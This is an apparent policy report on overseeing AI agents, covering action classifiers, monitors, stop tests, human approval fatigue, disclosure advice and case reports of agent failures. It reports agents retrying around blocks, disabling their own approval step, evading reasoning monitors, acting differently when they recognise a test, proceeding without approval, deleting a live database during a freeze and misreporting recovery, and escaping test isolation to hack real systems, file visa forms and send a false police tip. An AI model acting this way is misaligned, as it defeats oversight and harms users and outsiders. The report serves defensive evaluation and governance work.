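This limits the disruption from false alarms, but it also gives a badly behaved agent several chances. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous attempts and each attempt were independent, an agent that made three would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through. This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and the system tells the agent not to work around a block. Still, the risk from repeated attempts is a reason for a disclosure to state how many blocks trigger an escalation.

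### Monitors that can halt an agent

Auto mode checks an action before it happens, while other monitors watch the whole task. Partnership on AI uses the term "real-time failure detection" for automated systems that track an agent as it works, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or hand the decision to a human. It recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps, because no single check will catch every kind of failure. For example, checking payments one at a time could miss a series of normal-looking payments that add up to a suspicious total.

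These monitors can cost about as much to run as the agent itself. They can also err in the same two ways as escalation, overwhelming people with alerts if they are too sensitive or missing serious failures if they aren't sensitive enough.

OpenAI runs a monitor on Astra that reads the model's written reasoning and its actions. When the monitor detects a potentially severe problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can then review what happened and decide whether to resume. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs in parallel with the agent. A company that described it as an approval gate would therefore be misleading its customers.

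What the monitor can do also depends on how a company connects to the model. OpenAI doesn't apply it to one of its older programming interfaces. For some requests through a newer interface, the monitor can send alerts but can't pause the agent, because the system has no lasting record of the conversation. A company therefore needs to check how its agent connects before claiming that a monitor can stop it.

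Monitors can fail for the same reasons as agents. Shavit and colleagues warn that hidden instructions in a document could hijack both the agent and its monitor if both read the document. Anthropic reduces this risk by showing its classifier only the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take, not the web pages, files and other results that the agent reads. The classifier also doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous.

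With this design, the classifier can't check some facts, such as whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. Anthropic tried including the agent's explanations and the results of its actions, but the classifier then did worse on overeager actions. When it was given only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

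OpenAI's approach depends more on the model's written reasoning, which has become less informative. Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Astra can also sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to, though this doesn't show that it does so in normal use. Its evasion rate was close to zero when a sensitive monitor made for that test could see its actions as well as its reasoning.

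### Do agents stop when told to?

Several of OpenAI's tests examine what an agent does after it is told not to continue. In one, a reviewing model blocks an action and tells the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command, while Astra never tried. In another, the agent meets a software warning, such as a message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%.

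OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have learned their answers. The warnings mostly concerned low-stakes matters, and OpenAI switched off outside safeguards that might have stopped the agents. Even so, agents evidently don't reliably stop a task when a request is denied. They seem to obey a reviewer's explicit instruction more often than a warning they find in the software, although the two tests used different situations.

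The nearest test to pressing a stop button involves changing an agent's permissions while it is working. OpenAI gave dots a task and, partway through, revoked a permission or changed what they could do. The dots passed 45 of 49 cases (91.8%), including all 17 in which the permission change was explicit. The four failures involved some ambiguity about the limits.

Agents also lose track of limits over time. In a related test, dots completed five or ten tasks between a first and a final one. The limits often changed between tasks, and dots had to infer many of the changes from business records and earlier decisions. They moderately exceeded their limits in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten, for example by carrying information from one task into another. OpenAI saw no severe violations, but the trend is a good reason to restate permissions, or start a new session, before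 an important task.

An agent may also ask for permission and then continue without waiting for the answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it continued after receiving only automated messages. An instruction to ask is therefore weaker than an approval gate, which blocks the agent until a human approves.

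In the same exercises, clear limits greatly reduced attacks on systems outside the exercise. Astra made such attacks, all simulated, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 with a more explicit ban.

Agents sometimes stop without anyone telling them to. Anthropic reviewed exercises in which Claude models went beyond their limits and found that some of the models had tried to stop the task. This is encouraging, but it happens too irregularly to list as a safeguard in a disclosure.

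Whether an agent obeys an instruction to stop matters less to a deployer if the software can cut off the agent's access. The deployer then needs to know how much still happens after someone presses the stop button. A wholesaler, for example, could start several runs of 40 test payments, press stop at different points, and record how many payments still leave the account, how long after the stop the last one leaves, and whether any other agents keep working. It could then disclose a result such as "In 20 tests, at most one payment left after the stop, within four seconds."

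### How far test results apply to live work

Most of these tests contain far more difficult cases than an agent would meet in a normal week. OpenAI says results from its adversarial tests don't represent error rates in everyday use. Agents can also do worse in live work than in a test, because customers, suppliers and software produce situations the test designers didn't anticipate.

To get closer to everyday use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had a new model produce the final turn, while another model simulated any tool responses. A monitor flagged 34 severe actions by Astra, or 0.063% of tasks, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are far lower than in the adversarial tests. However, the tasks came from OpenAI's own engineers, so the rates may not apply to a benefits office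 or a wholesaler.

One of Astra's severe actions began when an employee asked it to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper more permissions than it needed and switched off its approval step without asking. Such a change could make a company's statement that "a human approves every action" false, even if no employee had changed the setting. Agents shouldn't have permission to alter their own approval gates or those of other agents.

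Agents may also behave differently when they believe a setting is simulated. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, and 50.6% at the maximum, contained reasoning with signs that it recognised a test. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the high setting. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about how well-behaved Astra is.

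Recognising a test could make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The agent might behave unusually well, or it might take a reckless action because it thinks no real person can be hurt. The second is one possible explanation for Astra's simulated attacks, though the UK AI Security Institute was still investigating how much it influenced them. An agent can also be wrong about what is real, as some models were in earlier security incidents, so it is not very reassuring that an agent thought it was in a simulation.

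In the replayed Codex tasks, Astra showed signs of recognising a test 9.6% of the time. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Test recognition is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, though a model could recognise a test without showing it in its written reasoning.

A deployer can avoid the problem of simulation by checking a random sample of its agent's real decisions. In the earlier example, the wholesaler's agent paid 9,330 invoices without asking. Suppose a careful accountant examines a random 300 of them. If none of the 300 should have gone to a human, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1% for the share of missed invoices, or about 93 of the 9,330.

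The agent correctly escalated 180 invoices. If there really were 93 misses, it would have failed to escalate about a third of the invoices that needed a human. Such invoices are rare, so a random sample has to be very large to measure the miss rate well. The accountant would learn more from the same 300 checks by using most of them on new suppliers, changed bank details and amounts just below $500, where misses are most likely. The rest could be a smaller random sample to catch problems that nobody expected.

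## Human oversight in use and in experiments

An approval gate protects people only if the reviewer notices when something is wrong. Usage records show that people approve nearly everything their agents ask for. In experiments with planted errors or unauthorised actions, reviewers let through from a quarter to 86% of them, depending on the task and what the reviewers could see.

### Four forms of oversight

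People can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent as it works, review its work afterwards, or hold a control that stops it.

| Form | Time it takes | Information the person needs | Authority the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A prompt answer to every request | The exact action and the steps that led to it | To refuse |
| Watching live | Attention throughout the task | A view of the agent's work that a person can keep up with | To pause, correct or take over |
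| Reviewing afterwards | A fixed period, possibly days later | A complete record and the original request | To reverse the action or compensate whoever it harmed |
| Holding a stop control | Very little until something goes wrong | An alert or complaint | To stop the agent without asking a manager |

Many products combine these forms. In Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool for supervising web-browsing agents, the user can edit the plan, take over the browser, approve irreversible actions and check the final answer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests matching the form to the risk, with a log and later review for low-risk browsing, and a preview or approval for high-impact actions. Later review suits an agent that files documents, but it is little use once a payment has reached a fraudster.

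A reviewer with plenty of time and full authority can still lack the information needed to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this request will probably approve it, because the recipient is correct and the file name looks normal.

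A conflict of interest can also compromise a reviewer's authority. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the reviewer not be someone who benefits from approval. For example, a salesperson on commission is a poor choice to approve an agent's discounts.

Supervising an agent live can divide a person's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised web-browsing agents had to follow both the agent's written plan and its actions on screen. Oversight helped them avoid some manipulative web designs, but they became more vulnerable to those outside the agent's immediate path.

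Later review is easy to skip because the work is already finished. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 agent-written code changes that projects accepted in May and June 2026. Of these, 44% had no human reviewer on record, though someone may have read the code without recording it.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Most of the available usage data comes from Anthropic and concerns programmers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

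Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but the figures don't prove it. The data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised their agents differently from the start.

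Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% share applies to experienced users, they correct the agent in roughly 3% of turns, but nobody knows how many turns needed correcting.

The agent also stops to ask questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, so these counts don't measure how often it stopped needlessly or failed to stop when it should have.

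Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), perhaps because approving every step of a long task is impractical.

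People seem to pay more attention to an agent's plans than to its individual actions. Using data from about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimated that users make around 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user instruction led to about ten agent actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of requests for permission to act.

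A company could therefore ask its clerk to approve a weekly payment plan instead of 30 separate payments. This would make good use of the clerk's attention, but it wouldn't catch an agent that departs from the plan halfway through, as in the report.csv example.

### Approval rates and fatigue

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. The agent may have improved, or users may have become less careful. The mix of prompts may also have changed as more people switched off the ones that annoyed them. A quarter of interactive sessions now start in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

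*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions.

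*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 bug reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including a few of the same cases, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that script to run. The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong.

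Meanwhile, agents are gaining more ways to take action. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, classifies 177,436 publicly available agent tools by whether they read information, analyse it or take action. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65%. Most of these tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but some carry out financial transactions.

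The study measured use by downloads, so a tool that someone downloaded and never ran counts the same as one that runs all day. It shows that agents increasingly have tools whose actions someone may need to check, but it didn't measure approvals, so it doesn't show whether anyone checks them.

### How many planted errors reviewers catch

Anthropic ran the largest experiment on approval prompts. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

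Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of those it allowed, so combining their judgement with the classifier's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

There are good reasons to expect programmers to do better at work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The programmer Simon Willison, who accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, wrote in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. Still, even a fourfold improvement on 13.6% would leave almost half of the dangerous commands approved.

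The invoice agent's $500 limit was based on the assumption that a clerk catches 60% of wrong payments. If the clerk catches only 13.6%, a $6 review would pay for itself only on payments above about $2,200, and at 5%, only above $6,000. The wholesaler should find out why the clerk misses so many errors rather than raise the limit, which would let more of them through.

Reviewers can also miss errors when they have time to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each do six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. The participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

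This fits automation bias, a long-known pattern in which people accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves. Advanced Python programmers fixed more of the hidden defects than beginners did (57% versus 17%), though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants who found a defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. A company could therefore look for suspiciously quick approvals, but a minimum review time alone wouldn't make anyone read more carefully.

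A visible failure may make people more alert for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after one with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but if the effect is real, one training exercise a year won't keep reviewers alert.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how careful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they fixed the error). A staff survey measures perceived oversight, and a log of clicks measures part of behavioural oversight. Measuring effective oversight requires knowing where the errors are.

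### Whether better explanations help

One possible solution is to show reviewers more of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 people. In the first, participants used the normal display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries, and found it tiring to read. According to one participant's log, the agent had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two.

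The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They measured its effects with Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Participants found errors faster with the new display (g = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were much more confident that the agent was right (0.85).

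With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is still concerning, because people who are sure an answer is right have little reason to check it again. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

Hossain and colleagues had more success. They assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four displays, and every volunteer approved or refused 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

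| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

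The last display would tell the reviewer that the agent built report.csv from raw invoice rows and now wants to send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Organising those facts seemed to help further, but the 95% interval around the adjusted estimate of a 7.9-percentage-point gain ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. When the violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two displays.

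The wholesaler's clerk gets 670 requests for every 10,000 invoices, so spending an extra 17 seconds on each to read the better information would add about three hours of work. That seems reasonable for halving the unsafe approvals. But these volunteers knew they were there to judge requests, and half of what they saw was unsafe, so a clerk who sees one bad invoice a week may well do worse.

### Whether fewer prompts help

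If too many requests make reviewers careless, sending fewer should make them more careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this and finds that escalating more often can make a system less safe once its reviewers tire. The result comes from a model rather than from observing people, so it depends on how quickly reviewers are assumed to tire.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the idea on 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests. The other 7, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

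| Who decided | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46% |
| The user set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") | 10.9 | 39.6% | 67% |

Showing users fewer prompts didn't make them more careful. The model removed eight harmless prompts and still showed users all seven unrequested actions, but users blocked slightly less than when they saw every prompt. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this result doesn't contradict the decline Anthropic measured after 50 prompts.

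The group that wrote its own rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what they were asked about. They may have assumed their rules had already removed anything harmful. Some of the difference could come from the sample, because Yan put all later recruits in this group instead of assigning them at random.

Not every approval was a mistake. Even among people who approved each action individually, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have thought the call useful. Other approvals are harder to explain this way. In the rules group, 17 of the 29 people asked about permanently deleting an old work timesheet agreed, although nobody had requested the deletion.

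A company that wants fewer prompts should therefore look at which prompts it removes and whether people then make better judgments about the rest. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so asking them how protected they felt wouldn't have revealed the difference.

### What a high approval rate means

Usage records and experiments seem to support different conclusions. If people approve 97% of an agent's requests, the approval rate alone can't show whether the agent is reliable, as its developer might say, or whether nobody is reading the requests, as a critic might say.

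Let b be the share of requests that a reviewer should refuse, and r, as before, the reviewer's catch rate. If reviewers never refuse a good request, the approval rate is:

1 − b × r

Two agents can have the same approval rate even when reviewers let through far more bad requests from one than from the other. If 3% of an agent's requests are bad and the reviewer catches them all, the approval rate is 97% and no bad requests get through. If 20% are bad and the reviewer catches 15% of those, the approval rate is still 97%, but 17 of every 100 requests are bad ones that the reviewer approved.

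Approval rates can also be high without fatigue. OpenAI reported that its automated reviewer approved 99.1% of requests by its employees' coding agents to act outside their normal limits. Software doesn't tire, so that rate must have another cause, such as a low share of bad requests or a reviewer that is too lenient.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. Agents therefore shouldn't treat repeated approval as permission to stop asking for it.

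A company can tell the two explanations apart by planting known errors, because it then knows how many requests the reviewer should have refused. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls these errors canaries. They are a practical way to carry out the audits of human oversight that IMDA advises.

Suppose the wholesaler adds 20 false invoices to the clerk's requests over three months and blocks payment on all of them. If the clerk refuses 12, the catch rate is 60%, which matches the original assumption. But with so few trials, the 95% interval runs from 36% to 81%, and the break-even threshold could be from about $370 to $830. Twenty false invoices are enough to show that a clerk is approving everything, but not to set a precise limit.

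The result applies only to the kinds of error the company plants. A clerk may reliably notice a misspelt supplier name but never notice a changed bank account, so the false invoices should resemble real frauds and past mistakes. Staff who know about the checks may read more carefully for a while. That is a benefit if the checks continue, but it means a single test can overstate how well staff normally catch errors.

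### Green's objection to oversight requirements

Some critics think human oversight fails for reasons beyond reviewer fatigue. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect. The requirement can then make things worse, because it lets an agency adopt a faulty system, claim that a human will correct it and avoid responsibility when the human doesn't.

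Suppose a benefits office's agent wrongly flags many honest claimants for fraud. When they complain, the office can reply that a caseworker makes every decision. If caseworkers accept nearly every flag, that reply is technically true, but their review gives claimants little protection, and the blame falls on a caseworker who had a few minutes per file.

One reply is that organisations can measure oversight and redesign it. In a test by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved less than half as many unsafe requests with the best display as with the worst. An office could run a similar test on its caseworkers, improve the display, reduce their caseload and test them again.

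This is a good reply, but it leaves much of the argument unanswered. Green would still allow human oversight if agencies justified using an algorithm, provided evidence that the planned oversight works, and got public approval before adopting the system. Even with the best display, people approved a quarter of unsafe requests, so a measured improvement may still not be enough. If the office's agent is wrong too often, the office should stop using it to flag fraud, however well its caseworkers perform.

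Anthropic objects to oversight requirements for a different reason. It argues that making people approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anyone safer, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic benefits commercially from fewer interruptions, but its experiment and the evidence on fatigue support its claim about approvals. Monitoring needs the same kind of proof as approvals do, so a company that relies on it should be able to show how quickly someone notices a planted fault and stops the agent.

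### What to disclose about human oversight

"A human is in the loop" could describe a trained accountant with the original invoice or someone who clicks "approve" 200 times a day. A useful disclosure would let readers tell which it is. The wholesaler's could include the following:

| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Which form of oversight applies to which actions | "A clerk approves payments above $500. We review a sample of smaller ones each month." |
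| What the reviewer sees | "The original invoice, the supplier's usual bank details and the reason the agent asked." |
| How much work the reviewer has | "About 35 requests a day, with a median of 40 seconds on each." |
| What the reviewer may do | "Refuse any payment or suspend the agent, without a manager's agreement." |
| What happens when nobody is available | "The payment waits until the next working day." |
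| How well the oversight works | "From July to September, the clerk approved 96% of real requests and refused 12 of 20 planted false invoices." |

A company will least want to publish the last row, since 12 out of 20 sounds poor next to a competitor's claim of "full human oversight". But there is a good case for giving the suppliers this figure, because suppliers who know that the clerk misses some false invoices have a reason to report a missing payment the same day.

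## Case reports of agent failures

In most of the five agent failures described here, which happened in 2025 and 2026, the agent had access that its task didn't need, and only an instruction or an assumption was there to prevent the damage. One failure happened in deployment, when Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. The other four happened in testing, where agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems, filed visa applications on a government website and sent a false murder tip to the police. Reports like these explain how a safeguard fails, but they can't show how often, because nobody knows how many failures went unnoticed or unpublished.

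### Replit's deleted database (deployment)

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs code in response to chat messages. He declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

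Lemkin noticed the loss himself. The agent wrongly told him that it couldn't undo the deletion, but he recovered the data with Replit's rollback feature. He described the episode on X, and within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating customers' development databases from their live ones and began work on a mode in which the agent can discuss a project without changing it.

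The freeze failed because it existed only as an instruction in the chat. The agent still had permission to alter the live database and didn't need approval to do so. Replit could have warned Lemkin with an accurate statement about human oversight: "The agent can change your live database without approval. A freeze is an instruction, which the agent may not follow." Replit could have written this before anything went wrong, because it describes permissions and doesn't require predicting what the model will do.

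The agent also gave a wrong answer about the rollback, and a customer who believed it might have given up on data that was still recoverable. Recovery instructions therefore belong in a document that people can find without asking the agent that caused the damage.

### The breach of Hugging Face (testing)

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was testing the models without the extra safeguards it puts on its public products, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains. Developers do this to measure what a model can do without restrictions.

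OpenAI could not have disclosed the flaw, because nobody there knew about it. But it could have disclosed the test's risk class: the models were skilled at hacking, their usual safeguards were off, and the safety of everyone outside depended heavily on the isolation. Readers would then have asked what would happen if the isolation failed, who was watching, and how quickly they could cut the connection.

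### Claude's break-ins during security tests (testing)

The Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected.

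In one case, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website. When the model couldn't reach the fictional target, it moved on to the real one. Anthropic had contacted two of the three affected organisations by the time IT Brief New Zealand covered the story, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem for a different reason. In an exercise, it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately switched on internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

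The two cases need different disclosures. Before AISI's tests, anyone who knew the settings (a model skilled at hacking, with safeguards off and internet access) could have seen the danger, so an accurate risk class would have been enough. Before its own tests, Anthropic would have stated in good faith, but wrongly, that the test network had no internet access. Such a statement needs supporting evidence, such as the date of the last failed attempt to reach the internet from inside the network.

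### Twenty visa applications (testing)

Another Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Sometimes the practice page failed to load or the model closed it, and the model then submitted the application on the State Department's real website (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*). This account of the cause comes from a small news site, so it is less well supported than the dates and numbers, which come from a State Department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

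The model filed one application in May 2026 and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered them in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none.

The single application in May did no harm, but it was an early warning that nobody noticed. If someone had noticed it within two months, Anthropic could have blocked the live site before the model submitted 19 more applications. Anthropic had begun a review of its test records in July, but the review concentrated at first on cybersecurity tests rather than form-filling exercises like this one.

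The missing statement concerns halting, and could accurately have read "If the practice page is unavailable, nothing stops the agent from using the real one." Anthropic could have checked whether the live site was reachable. It could have found out whether the model would actually go there by deliberately breaking the practice page and watching what the model did. Deployers can run the same test with little effort. The wholesaler could take its test payment page offline and see whether the invoice agent stops, asks the clerk or looks for another way to pay.

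Cross rightly points out that persistence, the ability to find a way round an obstacle, also makes agents useful. But a halting rule doesn't have to remove all of it. The rule could let the agent reload the practice page any number of times but stop it from substituting a different website.

### A false tip to Philadelphia police (testing)

Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. On one of the pages, the Philadelphia police asked the public for information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page and asking the police to get in touch.

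ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) and Anthropic's own publications give the sequence of events:

- **18 July 2026, 11:27 pm:** The model submits the tip. The police website flags it as spam, and it never reaches a homicide investigator.
- **28 September:** Anthropic finds the tip in its records.
- **7 October:** Anthropic tells the police, who hadn't known about it.
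- **9 October:** Anthropic publishes its report, and the police issue a statement calling the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's instructions banned buying things, opening or signing in to accounts, giving personal details and sending anything destructive. They didn't ban submitting forms. The model could therefore send the tip, a false lead in a murder case, without clearly breaking any rule, though the tip was arguably "destructive".

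If Anthropic had published the list of forbidden actions, a careful reader could have noticed that it omitted forms. Such lists tend to have gaps because the person who writes one has to think of everything that could go wrong. A list of permitted actions is safer. For example, "The agent may read pages and follow links, and may do nothing else" would have prohibited using the tip form without mentioning it.

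Only the police's own spam filter contained the failure. Officials didn't explain why it caught the tip, so Anthropic may have been lucky. Under some definitions, the tip would count as a near-miss rather than an incident because it caused no known harm and arguably broke no rule, although police could have wasted days on it if it had got through.

When an agent can affect strangers, a disclosure is useful to the auditors, customers and regulators who can demand a change before the agent runs. It would not have helped the police or the State Department directly, because neither had any reason to look up the safety criteria of an agent it had never heard of.

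### Three clocks

The Philadelphia police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip, a figure that combines two delays with different causes. It is better to measure three intervals for each failure. The first runs from the event until someone at the responsible organisation detects it, the second from detection until the organisation notifies those affected, and the third from that notice until the organisation repairs the fault.

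| Case | Occurrence to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database (deployment) | Short; the customer found it | None; the customer already knew | Days, for the first changes |
| Visa application in May (testing) | About four months | About two weeks at most | A day at most |
| Visa applications in August (testing) | One to two months | About two weeks at most | A day at most |
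| Philadelphia tip (testing) | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days at most |

The repair times for Anthropic's cases are upper limits, because the company announced on 9 October that it had already switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The police heard about the tip after 81 days, and Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72. If the company had promised to notify people within three days of detecting a failure, and had done so, the police would still have waited 75 days. A short notice period can therefore still allow a very slow response, because it starts only when the company detects the failure.

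The sample answer for the invoice agent has the same defect, because its deadlines for suspending the agent and telling the supplier both start when the error is detected. If the agent pays $4,000 into the wrong account, the wholesaler might not find out until the supplier complains about an overdue bill a month later.

A regular check puts a number on the first clock. Suppose the wholesaler compares all its unresolved payments with its suppliers' records every T days, and each check catches a given error with probability r. An error happens on average halfway between two checks, so the first check comes T/2 days later. It takes 1/r checks on average to catch the error, which adds (1/r − 1) further intervals. The average delay is:

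**T × (1/r − 1/2)**

With weekly checks that catch every error, the average delay is 3.5 days. It rises to about 8 days if each check catches only 60% of errors, and to 35 days if those checks are monthly. The formula assumes that each check is equally likely to catch an error, even one that earlier checks missed. If the same clerk misses an error for the same reason each time, the delay could be much longer. Still, adding "We check every payment against supplier records each week" would make the invoice agent's disclosure more useful.

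Detection seems to be fastest when the failure hurts the person using the agent. Lemkin needed his database, so he noticed it was gone. Outsiders are less likely to notice, as the cases of the police and two of the hacked organisations show, but some do. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude also used URL shorteners to get around limits on a tool for fetching pages, and that the operator of one of them, da.gd, contacted Anthropic. An agent that deals with outsiders should therefore have a contact address that they can find.

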